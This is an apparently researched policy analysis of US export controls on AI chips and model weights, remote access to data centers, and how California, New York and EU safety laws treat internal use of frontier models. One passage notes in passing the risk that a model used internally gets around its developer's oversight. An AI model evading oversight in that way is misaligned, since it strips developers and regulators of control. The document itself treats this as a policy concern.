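3. Multiply by the 7.8 million seconds in 90 days. The total is about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

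By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to train a model is six times its active parameters (the learned numbers it uses for each token) times the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens with about 37 billion active parameters. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which 600 chips could do in a little over four months. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, also from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, and would take the same chips nearly four years.

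These are rough estimates. Some developers train partly with 8-bit numbers, which chips process about twice as fast, and training methods have improved since 2024, so the same amount of computing probably produces a better model now. But a lab usually uses a lot of computing on experiments before the final run, though it could spread those over several unlinked data centers more easily than the final run.

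A single data center under the threshold is far too small to train a model that competes with the best of 2026, but large enough to train one that would have been competitive two years earlier. BIS wrote that the rule keeps chips from being used "at a computing power level that can be used for training or running" advanced models. The threshold does not prevent running them, because a few hundred chips can run most finished models for many users at once.

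### The exception for recommendation systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products each user sees. BIS gives online retailers and social media companies as examples, and says it exempted these systems because they don't pose the same threat to national security.

The exception makes commercial sense. A Chinese company with shoppers in Brazil or viewers in Indonesia wants to run its recommender near them so that pages load quickly, and choosing which shoes to display is not a military use of computing.

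The security argument for the exemption is weaker for social media. BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of advanced AI, and a social media recommender decides which posts spread. When Congress required ByteDance to sell TikTok in 2024, it also barred the two from continuing to cooperate on the recommendation algorithm. Under the 2026 rule, a Chinese social media company can rent chips abroad to run such an algorithm without anyone needing a license for that use.

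The exception also depends on what the customer uses the chips for, which the operator may be unable to see. Operators could once get a fair idea from how the machines behaved. A traditional recommender spends much of its time looking up entries in very large tables of users and products, which strains the memory more than the processors, whereas training a language model keeps many chips doing matrix multiplication in sync for weeks at a time.

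Newer recommenders work much more like language models. In 2025 Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, described a system called OneRec that gives each video a short code, much as a language model breaks text into tokens. A single model reads the codes of the videos a user has watched and generates the codes of the ones to show next. Kuaishou then adjusts the model to users' preferences with methods also used on chatbots. An operator who sees only power use and network traffic probably couldn't tell training such a system from training a language model of the same size.

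The size of the job is a better clue, since recommenders have usually been much smaller than leading language models. Thousands of chips working on one training run for two months would be a reason to ask questions. An operator could also inspect the customer's software, run that software itself, as Oracle would have done for TikTok, or require the customer by contract to run only recommenders. A customer may well refuse inspections that expose its code or its users' data.

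Even a company that honestly rents chips to run a recommender has spare capacity, because it needs the most chips in the evening, when people are watching videos, and far fewer before dawn. Suppose it rents 6,000 chips at 20,000 TPP each, together ten times the threshold, and trains a language model on them for five hours every night. The training would use about a fifth of the capacity, or twice the threshold on average, and would fall outside the exception. The operator might see only that its customer's chips were busy at night.

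A company could also stretch the exception without lying. It might train a general language model, teach it to recommend products, and put it in a shopping app that also answers questions. The finished product is a commercial recommender. If the exception also covers training the general model, it allows what the rule is meant to restrict. If it doesn't, the operator has to know which stage its customer has reached.

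### American-owned data centers in five countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS considers the risk that chips will be diverted from these countries higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

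Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from this country requirement if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. This improves on Huawei's temporary license, under which exporters kept their certifications in their own files. But an exporter that knows what it shipped and to whom may still have little idea who logs in afterward.

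The rule in effect contains an affiliate exemption. An American cloud company can supply its subsidiary in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. This makes some sense for enforcement, since US officials can penalize the American parent, as OFAC did with Berkshire Hathaway over its Turkish subsidiary. It also gives American companies a commercial advantage unrelated to security.

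The weakness is that a company's headquarters location is a poor guide to who owns it. A company headquartered in California would still qualify if a Chinese investor held a stake in it as large as Inspur's stake in the parent of Aivres.

The exemption does not cover section 744.24, so the American company still needs a license if its data center in Johor rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers.

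### The 90-day deadline and shipments under way

A data center that was already supplying Chinese customers above the threshold when BIS published the rule may continue for 90 days, until February 17, 2027. After that, it must have a license or "face future export restrictions". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the 90 days were for companies with pending chip sales, but the rule gives them to data centers. A separate 30-day clause covers shipments under way only if they meet certain conditions.

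The operator must have the license by the deadline, and a pending application does not count. That could be difficult, since some applicants to the program for approved factories in China waited more than a year for an answer. Comments on the new rule close on January 19, which leaves operators only four weeks before the deadline to learn whether BIS intends to change it.

The threatened penalty matters most to operators that plan to buy more American chips, while one that already has all it wants can ignore the penalty more easily, at least until its equipment needs replacing. BIS may also find it hard to hold to the date, since Huawei's temporary license also began with 90 days and BIS kept extending it.

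The following examples show how the parts of the rule work together. They assume that the chips are rated at 20,000 TPP and that no other control applies.

| Arrangement | Is a license needed under the rule? |
|---|---|
| An Indonesian company buys 2,300 chips to rent to a Shanghai start-up | Yes, because of both the country and the customer |
| An American cloud company sends 2,000 chips to its own data center in Malaysia for Japanese customers | No, if the exporter files reports |
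| Two years later, that data center rents 1,000 of the chips to a Beijing company | Yes, because the use has changed |
| A data center in Japan rents 500 chips to a Beijing company | No, because 10 million TPP is below the threshold |
| A data center in Japan rents 6,000 chips to a Chinese retailer for recommending products | No, because of the recommender exception |
| A data center in Virginia rents 1,000 chips to a Beijing company | No, because nobody exports the chips |

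### Whether the earlier rentals were legal

Morrison Foerster reports that BIS also made "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of existing data centers that Chinese companies use remotely.

The dispute probably depends on whether chips that someone buys to rent to a Chinese company are "for" that company, the question that the INF Tech deal raised.

BIS described section 744.24 as a "new control" and an "extension" of the existing ones, which suggests that those did not already cover these rentals. Its cloud opinions also suggest this. BIS could answer that those opinions dealt with shared services, and that buying racks of chips for one known customer was always different. That argument is somewhat persuasive for the Indonesian deal, but much less so for an ordinary cloud service with a few Chinese clients.

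If BIS showed that the Indonesian deal had needed a license, the maximum penalty could be around $200 million, twice the deal's value. Applied Materials paid a penalty at that rate. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that BIS's May 2026 guidance directed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which may mean that BIS plans to look more closely at past sales.

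The same guidance let data centers keep using their installed chips only "until further notice", and the 90-day deadline may end that permission for operators above the threshold. Both the guidance and the deadline seem to apply to a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia that trains models for its parent, and a cautious operator would apply for a license.

### Reactions

BIS issued the rule as an "interim final" rule, which took effect before the public could comment. BIS did not write it. The agency's press release credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS staff will still have to decide what counts toward the threshold and what qualifies as a recommender.

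China objected within a day. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry accused the United States of departing from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if it persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The warning came days before a meeting between Xi and Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

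Governments in Southeast Asia were more careful. BIS had warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules. Two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that Singapore does not condone companies using their links to the country to get around other countries' laws.

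Malaysia has more at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government also asked Washington for clarification and plans to notify 117 approved data center projects once the United States officially communicates its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026). Some of those projects may have been counting on Chinese customers.

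Lenders had begun to pull back before BIS announced the rule. Three days before the announcement, about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers were on hold, bankers told Teoh (2026) in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. Investors were already worried about the smuggling investigation and expected new controls. By late November, investors and lenders were reassessing projects that depended on Chinese demand, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). The rule probably added to their existing caution.

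Industry will give its detailed objections in comments to BIS. The outcome may depend as much on trade talks as on those comments, as it did with the Affiliates Rule. The suspension of that rule ends nine days before the comments are due.

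## Model weights and internal use of frontier models

Most of the controls so far cover things that someone has to ship. An AI developer uses its chips to produce a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines. The November 2026 rule that put new limits on chips also removed the only US export control written for weights.

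### Why weights are harder to control than chips

The weights of a large model take up little space. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about one terabyte. The engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 carried 60 hard drives of training data, and any one of them could have held a model of that size. Copying the model over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes less than 15 minutes.

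Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so counting the files on a developer's servers won't show whether someone else has a copy. By contrast, if a data center passes on fifty chips, an inspector with the sales records can find the shortfall. BIS also can't recall a copy of the weights the way it can order a shipment of chips back to port.

Weights also move in the course of ordinary work:

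- Every group of servers that answers users' requests needs its own copy, and a company with customers on several continents will usually keep copies near them.
- An engineer who is looking into a fault may put the weights on a test machine, perhaps at an office abroad.
- Developers save the weights many times during training, so that a crash doesn't cost them weeks of work, and they keep some of those backups at another site.

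All of this is "ordinarily incident" to running an AI company, so an exemption using that phrase would permit copies in many places. Huawei's temporary license covered a stock of equipment that could only shrink, but a similar license for weights would cover a growing stock, because anyone can copy a permitted copy. Weights also don't wear out, although they lose value as better models appear.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave similar reasons for controlling weights. A terrorist group that obtained the weights once could use the model's full range of capabilities permanently. It would also find it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with, say, a biological weapon.

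Anyone who obtains the weights still needs chips to run them, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Chip controls are therefore a weaker defense once the weights have leaked.

### The 4E091 control

The AI Diffusion Rule added classification 4E091 to the list of controlled items, alongside its limits on chips. The classification required a license to send the weights of some closed models anywhere in the world, including to allies. It covered models whose weights hadn't been published and whose training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations.

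BIS used the number of training operations as a stand-in for what a model can do, and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because smaller models were already stored on servers across the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

Under the assumptions used earlier for the remote access rule, the 600 chips that a data center can rent to Chinese companies without a license would need more than ten years to do that much training. A developer that wanted to finish in 90 days would need about 26,000 such chips.

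BIS left out models with published weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. Small research groups use them to study safety and build defenses, and small companies use them for products such as translation software. Weights would also be difficult to control after publication. Khawam makes this point in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, 2026) and argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

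One of the two extensions to the exclusion for published models covered closed models that were no better than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal these, so it exempted any model trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the most capable published model. This limit would rise whenever anyone, including a Chinese lab, published a stronger model.

This made sense as long as the number of training operations was a good guide to capability. But BIS itself noted that closed developers had private methods for getting more capability from the same computing power. Read literally, the exemption could have covered a closed model that was more capable than any open one, because its developer had trained it efficiently.

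The other extension let a company continue training a published model and keep the result to itself. The company could add 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25 percent of what it would take to match the best published model, whichever was more. BIS called this a relatively small amount. By the rough estimate given earlier, 2 × 10²⁵ operations is about six times the computing that DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

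The control also covered weights that a foreign developer produced abroad, if it trained them on chips subject to US export rules. It did not cover use of a model through a chatbot or a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. BIS wanted the weights to stay in secure places while people around the world used the models.

### Allied companies, foreign staff and foreign subsidiaries

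One license exception for weights covered companies that were headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories. These companies could store weights anywhere except Macau and the Country Group D:5 countries, provided the facility met set security guidelines. An American firm could have kept a copy at its subsidiary in Brazil but not at its subsidiary in Shanghai. A Polish company's subsidiary in Berlin would not have qualified, because Poland was not one of the 18.

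The affiliate exemption in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) came with a condition about the building. Unlike the EU's in-house exemption, the text did not expressly require the weights to be returned or deleted if an outsider bought the subsidiary. That requirement would have been useful for weights.

Showing controlled technology to foreign staff can count as an export even inside the United States, so under a worldwide license requirement, companies would have needed a license for almost every foreign engineer who worked on a leading model. BIS therefore exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or the 18 allies.

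The export rules already defined that term to include people employed for at least a year, and contractors who work full time and only for the company, under its direction. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a San Francisco lab could have worked on the weights without a license, but a researcher visiting for three months probably could not.

The exemption let companies show weights to staff, but it did not let staff take a copy home. An engineer would still have needed a license to carry the weights to Shanghai on a laptop. To use the exemption, companies did not have to screen these employees or have a written control plan, which BIS would have required under its abandoned 2008 proposal for in-house transfers.

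American subsidiaries of foreign companies were harder to deal with, because a transfer inside the United States is usually not an export. Suppose a Chinese group's California subsidiary rents 26,000 chips in Virginia and trains a model on them. The cloud company hands over the weights without anything crossing a border. The subsidiary would need a license to send the weights to its parent, but by then the cloud company no longer controls them.

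BIS responded by warning cloud companies that if they helped train a controlled model for a group based outside the allied countries, they should ask whether the customer meant to export it. If so, they should apply for a license or tell the customer to. A cloud company that ignored the warning risked aiding and abetting a violation. But a customer planning to send the weights home could answer no, and a cloud company that received a plausible answer would have had a reasonable defense.

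None of this operated, because BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed most of the rule in November 2026, including 4E091 and the license exception for weights.

### Which export rules still reach weights

The general export rules still apply to closed weights, as they do to most technology that no specific control covers. Sending software abroad or making it available for download counts as an export. A developer therefore needs a license to send weights to a country under a near-total embargo, such as Iran, or to a company on the Entity List whose entry covers everything subject to US export rules, such as Huawei. It also needs one if it knows the weights will be used in work on weapons of mass destruction or will go to certain military intelligence users.

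Exports to other recipients apparently require no license. An American lab could send its best weights to an unlisted company in Shanghai without government approval if it had no reason to know of a forbidden use. It could also send them to most unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies while BIS keeps the Affiliates Rule suspended. Such a sale is unlikely because labs guard their weights, which are very valuable. The missing control matters more for a group that trains its own model on rented American chips.

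A Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia to train a model, because the remote access rule doesn't apply there. Under 4E091, it would have needed a license to take home the weights of a large enough model, and BIS would have presumed denial. Now that 4E091 is gone, the company can generally take the model home.

Under BIS's old position on cloud software, using a model over a network is generally not an export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, that position holds only if the user can't download the software and receives no code, license key or controlled technology. An engineer in Shanghai who only sends questions to a model in Oregon receives none of these. An engineer who logs in to repair the model might be able to copy the weights, which a company relying on this position would have to prevent.

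The government has also reportedly restricted access by direct order. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models*, reports that in mid-2026 the White House told Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable. The White House withdrew the order within weeks, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access on July 1.

Mitchell describes the order once as covering foreign nationals and once as covering users outside the United States. A French engineer in Boston would be covered only under the first description. Mitchell also cites no legal basis for the order. Businesses abroad that had built the models into their products lost access with little notice, the kind of disruption that exemptions for routine operations usually prevent.

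### Anthropic's ownership rule

Developers' terms of service now cover some of the gaps in export rules. Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China and some other countries. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), in September 2025 it extended the refusal to companies in which owners in those countries hold more than 50 percent, directly or indirectly, wherever the companies operate.

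Anthropic said it made the change because groups from unsupported countries had kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) adds that the company was concerned such subsidiaries could use its technology to further military applications. According to a summary by OODA Loop, an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the company was closing a "loophole", and a source said the policy was partly aimed at Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore. The policy also applies to Russia, Iran and North Korea.

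OFAC's rule and the suspended Affiliates Rule apply at 50 percent ownership or more, while Anthropic's applies only above 50 percent. A joint venture that a Chinese group and a Malaysian one own equally would meet the government's test, if the Chinese group were on the relevant government list, but not Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic's statement also refers to ownership structures that subject a company to "control", so Anthropic could probably refuse the joint venture anyway. As a private seller, it would need neither proof nor a committee vote to do so.

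Anthropic's ownership rule has no published exemption for ordinary business. As worded, it would bar Volvo Cars, a Swedish company majority-owned by the Chinese carmaker Geely, from using Anthropic's model Claude to sort invoices in Gothenburg. Such a broad rule is simpler to apply than one based on what customers do, because Anthropic can check who owns a company more easily than it can judge the company's purpose. But the rule also excludes harmless customers and reduces Anthropic's sales.

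A customer can get around the rule by putting the shares in a friendly person's name, buying through a reseller or having its staff open personal accounts. Anthropic can close the accounts it finds, but a false answer about ownership doesn't carry the penalties that a false export certification does. Anthropic can also change the policy at any time.

The Decoder called Anthropic's policy the first of its kind at a major American AI company. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described it as the first time such a company had limited sales to China, which is less accurate because OpenAI's products were already unavailable there. Anthropic's policy was new because it considered who owns the customer, whereas OpenAI had relied on the customer's location. Location limits don't always bind a developer's business partners. When OpenAI cut off API traffic from China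 in 2024, Microsoft said its own cloud customers there could keep using OpenAI's models.

### What the safety laws count as internal use

Export and ownership rules govern who receives a model or its services. Laws in California, New York and the European Union cover the dangers of the models themselves, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control. Many of these laws' duties begin when a developer releases a model, so they may not apply to a model that stays inside the company.

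California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model before or when they deploy it, meaning make it available to a third party. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

Internal use is still partly covered. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

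New York's legislature started from a wider definition of deployment. Under the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, using a model counted as deploying it, except to train or develop the model, evaluate it or another frontier model, or comply with the law. A developer whose staff used an unreleased model to write advertising copy would have deployed it. The bill also exempted universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace much of its text with wording modeled on California's.

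The EU's AI Act has the broadest exemptions. It does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research and development, or to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes". Those processes must not be essential for providing a product or service to others or affect people's rights.

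Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create an exemption by itself. A developer that relies on this recital is therefore relying on an interpretation of the Act's definition of placing a model on the market.

Developers may sign the Act's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to protect unreleased weights against theft, including by insiders. They also describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to build or test other models. But the code explains duties under the Act, so it adds little for a model that the Act does not cover.

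| | Internal work left out | What still applies to it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Any use that doesn't make the model available to a third party, and third-party access mainly for development or evaluation | Framework and risk summaries, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Training, developing and evaluating models, legal compliance, academic research at universities | Duties for deployed models, for most other internal use |
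| EU AI Act | Research-only models, development before release and, under a recital, purely internal processes | None of the Act's duties for models, if the developer never puts the model on the market |

### Sister companies and contractors

Under these definitions, "internal" could stretch to a whole company group. Suppose a developer with 3,000 employees belongs to a group with 80,000. It finishes a powerful model and decides not to sell it. Its own engineers use the model first, then a sister company that designs drugs, then the staff of an outsourcing firm that handles the group's customer support.

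Under California's law, the engineers' use is not deployment. Whether the sister company's use is deployment depends on whether that company is a third party, a term the law does not define. The law defines affiliates, but uses the term to add up revenue. A developer could argue that the legislature treated the group as one business. The state could answer that a sister company is a separate legal person, and that legislators would have mentioned affiliates in the definition of deployment if they had wanted to exclude them. Both readings are reasonable, and the text doesn't settle the question.

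The outsourcing firm is more clearly a third party, since it has its own owners and other clients. But if its staff work only on the developer's systems and under the developer's managers, they look much like employees, and some of them would count as employees under the export rules. If they are testing the model, the exclusion for evaluation covers them whoever employs them. A contract could describe customer support as testing, because every conversation provides some feedback. The main obstacle to that argument is the word "primary" in California's definition.

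If the developer won all these arguments, tens of thousands of people could use the model without any public report on it. California officials would still receive the risk summaries, but how much they learned would depend on the developer, which writes the assessments and chooses what the summaries include.

The EU's recital is stricter about the sister company. Designing drugs for sale is hardly a purely internal process, and the model may be essential to the product. The recital is harder to apply to the developer's own engineers. If they use the unreleased model to write code for a chatbot that the company sells, a regulator could call the model essential for providing the chatbot. The company would reply that programmers could have written the code without it, but that argument weakens as models write more of the code.

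The wording may allow the stretched version of "internal use", but no public case has yet tested any of these readings. The corporate-group exemption in the Justice Department's data rule is limited to administrative or ancillary work, while California's law lets a developer use a model for any purpose as long as it stays inside the company.

### The case for leaving research free

Developers have good reasons for wanting internal research exempted. They have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so they could not comply with a law that required a full risk report before anyone used it. A single training run also produces many saved versions, and researchers may then try dozens of variations. Writing a public report on each would take time away from studying them, and reports on unreleased models would show rivals and thieves what was worth stealing.

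Outside researchers benefit from the exemptions too. California's exclusion for evaluation lets a developer give an independent laboratory early access without having to publish first. Without it, developers would have a reason to test alone. New York exempted universities because academics rarely have the lawyers and compliance staff of a large company. The exemption for foreign employees in 4E091 had a similar purpose. American labs recruit researchers worldwide, and requiring a license for each foreign hire would have slowed defensive work as much as any other work.

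These arguments are strong for testing and small experiments. They are weaker when a company uses an unreleased model every day as a tool, because the model can then cause harm through its ordinary work. It may have access to the company's code, its security systems and the weights of other models. California's legislators evidently had this in mind, since the safety framework must cover the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight during internal use.

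The boundary is especially hard to draw in AI development, where a model that writes training code for its successor is both a research tool and an employee's assistant. New York's original text exempted use for "developing" a frontier model, so it might have exempted this work entirely, even though a mistake in the code could carry over into the next model. An exemption limited to evaluation would leave this work regulated, along with a great deal of harmless programming.

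## Drafting tighter exemptions for weights, compute and capabilities

The eight cases involve ten exemptions or gaps, because the Iran sanctions and the Huawei listing each had two.

| Case | Exemption or gap | Family | How companies used it | Repair | Cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Foreign subsidiaries of American firms | None (gap) | Never an exemption | 2012 law penalizing the parent | Parents must watch even small foreign units |
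| Iran | U-turn dollar payments | Routine operations | Mostly as written, with Iranian names hidden | Deletion in 2008 | Foreign firms trading legally with Iran lost a way to pay |
| Chip factories in China | Approved plants | Routine operations, some between affiliates | As written | Revocation, then annual licenses | Factories can plan only a year ahead |
| Huawei | Temporary general license | Routine operations | Apparently as written | Tighter wording, then expiry | Rural carriers had to replace equipment |
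| Huawei | Affiliates that BIS had not named | None (gap) | Never an exemption | More listings, then the Affiliates Rule (suspended) | Exporters must trace their customers' owners |
| TikTok | Excepted data in the draft agreement | Affiliate and routine operations | Never in force | Law requiring a sale | ByteDance had to give up control of the American app |
| US bulk data rule | Corporate-group, compliance and clinical exemptions | All three | No documented abuse, though the FDA objected to some exempt trials | None in the rule; the FDA set its own conditions | Some trials need an American laboratory |
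| AI chips outside China | Renting chips abroad | None (gap) | Never an exemption | Remote access rule | Data centers must check customers and seek licenses |
| Remote access rule | Recommender systems | Routine operations | Too new to know | None yet | Closer checks would expose customers' software |
| Model weights | Internal use under safety laws | Routine operations, possibly affiliate | No public case | None yet | Reports could help rivals and thieves |

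On the public record, companies used exemptions as written or did business that no rule covered, and they rarely had to lie. Officials then usually ended the exemption instead of rewriting it. OFAC tried excluding particular banks from U-turns, and BIS tried tightening the wording of Huawei's license, but both exemptions ended within little more than two years.

These gaps were slow to close. Congress took 17 years to make American parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' trade with Iran, and BIS took 18 years to end the factory approvals. BIS closed the rental gap four years after it first controlled AI chips.

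The cases differ most in whether fixing an exemption late still helps. A Chinese company that loses access to rented chips can no longer train models on them, and Huawei's old equipment wears out. But a government that has copied personal data or model weights keeps them after the rule changes, so drafters have to get those exemptions right the first time.

### Purposes and excluded items

A drafter can list the permitted purposes and allow nothing else, or use a general phrase such as "ordinarily incident to" running the business. The Justice Department's data rule combines a list with that phrase in its exemption for corporate groups, but the word "including" before the list means the general phrase sets the exemption's scope. The same phrase governs the rule's exemption for financial services. In one example in CustomsMobile's copy, an American bank voluntarily shares customers' data in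 bulk with Chinese banks to detect fraud. The sharing is exempt if it follows industry practice, so banks could widen the exemption by changing their practices. AI developers change how they store and run models much faster than banks change their practices.

A closed list is safer but goes out of date, and someone has to approve each addition. Drafters can avoid some arguments by tying the exempt purpose to a document. For example, the data rule exempts work under a federal grant, but a research institution can't give a foreign laboratory genomic data under a grant that only pays for equipment. An auditor can check this by reading the grant.

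An exemption can also exclude the controlled item by name. General License H let foreign subsidiaries trade with Iran but not sell goods from the United States, so OFAC could penalize Keysight without arguing about the purpose of its sales. The data rule's corporate-group exemption has no such exclusion, which is why a factory in China may receive American employees' fingerprints. Excluding the item does little to hinder exempt work that doesn't need it, such as running a payroll without access to model weights. Repairing a model does require its weights, so an exemption for repairs needs other protections.

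### Owners, amounts and dates

An exemption for affiliates needs a test of who ultimately owns the recipient. A test based on where the recipient is headquartered would not have flagged Megaspeed, and an ownership threshold misses an investor who has control but few shares.

BIS's January 2026 rule on H200 chips requires the laboratories that test the chips before export to be headquartered in the United States and not controlled by any company from a Country Group D:5 country. Such checks take time, so they suit exemptions with few recipients. A developer can investigate everyone with a stake in the dozen companies that hold its weights, but a seller of electronic parts can't do the same for thousands of customers.

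A volume cap limits the damage if the other conditions fail, provided drafters add up the amounts properly. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips would not have counted toward that total, so thirty buyers at the limit could have brought in about 51,000 more. The November 2026 rule avoids part of this problem by counting linked data centers together.

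A developer can slow the theft of model weights by capping the traffic leaving the machines that hold them. If a model fills one terabyte and those machines can send out only ten gigabytes a day, copying it takes 100 days. A cap on the number of copies would do little, because one stolen copy is enough. Answers to users' questions are mostly text and take up far less space than the weights, though a large service would need a higher traffic limit.

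Expiry dates work only if officials keep to them and companies can operate under them. BIS renewed Huawei's temporary license for short periods, which made it hard for carriers to plan, and it has set no end date for data centers using wrongly exported chips. A year is probably a reasonable term for most exemptions, if the agency has to publish its reasons for renewing one. An exemption for weights also needs to require recipients to delete their copies, which would otherwise still work after the permission ends.

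### Reports, liability and proof

Huawei's temporary license only required exporters to keep records, whereas the remote access rule requires monthly reports on some chips. Reporting takes a company little more work than keeping good internal records, and it gives officials a chance to notice changes.

Making the parent liable gives it a reason to read its subsidiaries' reports too. The 2012 Iran law did this without requiring proof that the parent knew about the sales. Parent liability does not help with outside customers and suppliers, for whom the data rule relies on contracts. Companies that give non-US partners access to bulk data must contractually bar those partners from passing it to a country of concern, according to Morrison Foerster's *An Unprecedented Cross-Border Data Regulatory Regime* (2025). But a company may never discover that a partner broke the contract, and a court can't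 order a foreign government to return the data.

Drafters also have to decide who must prove that an exemption applies. Usually the company judges for itself, and officials have to show later that it was wrong, which is harder when the evidence is abroad. Companies take a risk as well. NYU's *When Loopholes Create Liability Pitfalls* points out that broad controls on military uses still apply to goods outside the specific lists, so a company pursuing a loophole may face criminal liability.

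The rules for chip factories reverse the burden of proof. A factory must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless their designer is approved or the factory can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The approach is harsh on honest new designers, but they have their own blueprints, and officials would otherwise have to work out what a finished chip does.

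### The conditions on H200 exports

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) is the best recent model of conditions attached to a permission. It covers exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 from the United States to China or Macau. BIS previously reviewed license applications for these exports with a presumption of denial. It now reviews them case by case if the exporter makes a long set of certifications, and otherwise the presumption of denial still applies.

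Some of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. For each product, the computing power shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on such chips the same day, and Baker McKenzie concludes that the easier policy appears to be tied to chips on which the tariff has been paid.

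The conditions on use are more relevant to exemptions:

- The chips must not be for military, intelligence or weapons work, and nobody barred for those reasons or by the Entity List may get remote access to them.
- The exporter must obtain the buyer's procedures for checking its own customers and give them to BIS, along with a description of the site's physical security.
- The exporter must list the intended remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.
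- A buyer that rents out the chips, and the customers who rent them, may not pass on model weights trained on them to users the license application didn't disclose.
- An American laboratory with no stake in the deal must test a sample that it chooses from each shipment.

The list of remote users is the main improvement on older exemptions, because BIS sees the names before the chips leave. The condition on weights is also unusual, because it covers what a customer makes with the chips. BIS has since deleted 4E091, its general control on weights, so this is one of the few US export rules that still mention weights.

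The conditions have weaknesses too. The exporter gets the names from the Chinese buyer, who may be mistaken or lying. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" the certifications, but China has restricted visits by American officials before. The 50 percent cap is a ratio, so a seller that had shipped a million chips at home could send 500,000 to China. The ban on passing on weights is loosely worded. It covers users "not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization from BIS", which could mean either that disclosure is enough or that BIS must authorize every transfer.

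Oddly, the policy is also stricter on a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries than on the company at home. BIS will consider an application to send H200s to a company in Beijing on its merits, but it still presumes denial for the same company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

BIS expected 100 more applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork, but at its own figure of 29.7 minutes per application, the total would be 49.5 hours. Neither total includes collecting customer lists and arranging tests, which probably takes far longer.

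### A clause for weights

The clause below assumes that a developer needs a license to give a leading model's weights to another company or to anyone abroad. No such control exists today. The clause is a sketch for testing ideas, and a lawyer would have to add definitions.

1. A developer may share business records and systems with companies in its group for payroll, accounting, taxes, audits and staff communication. This does not permit anyone to receive weights or a login that could copy them.
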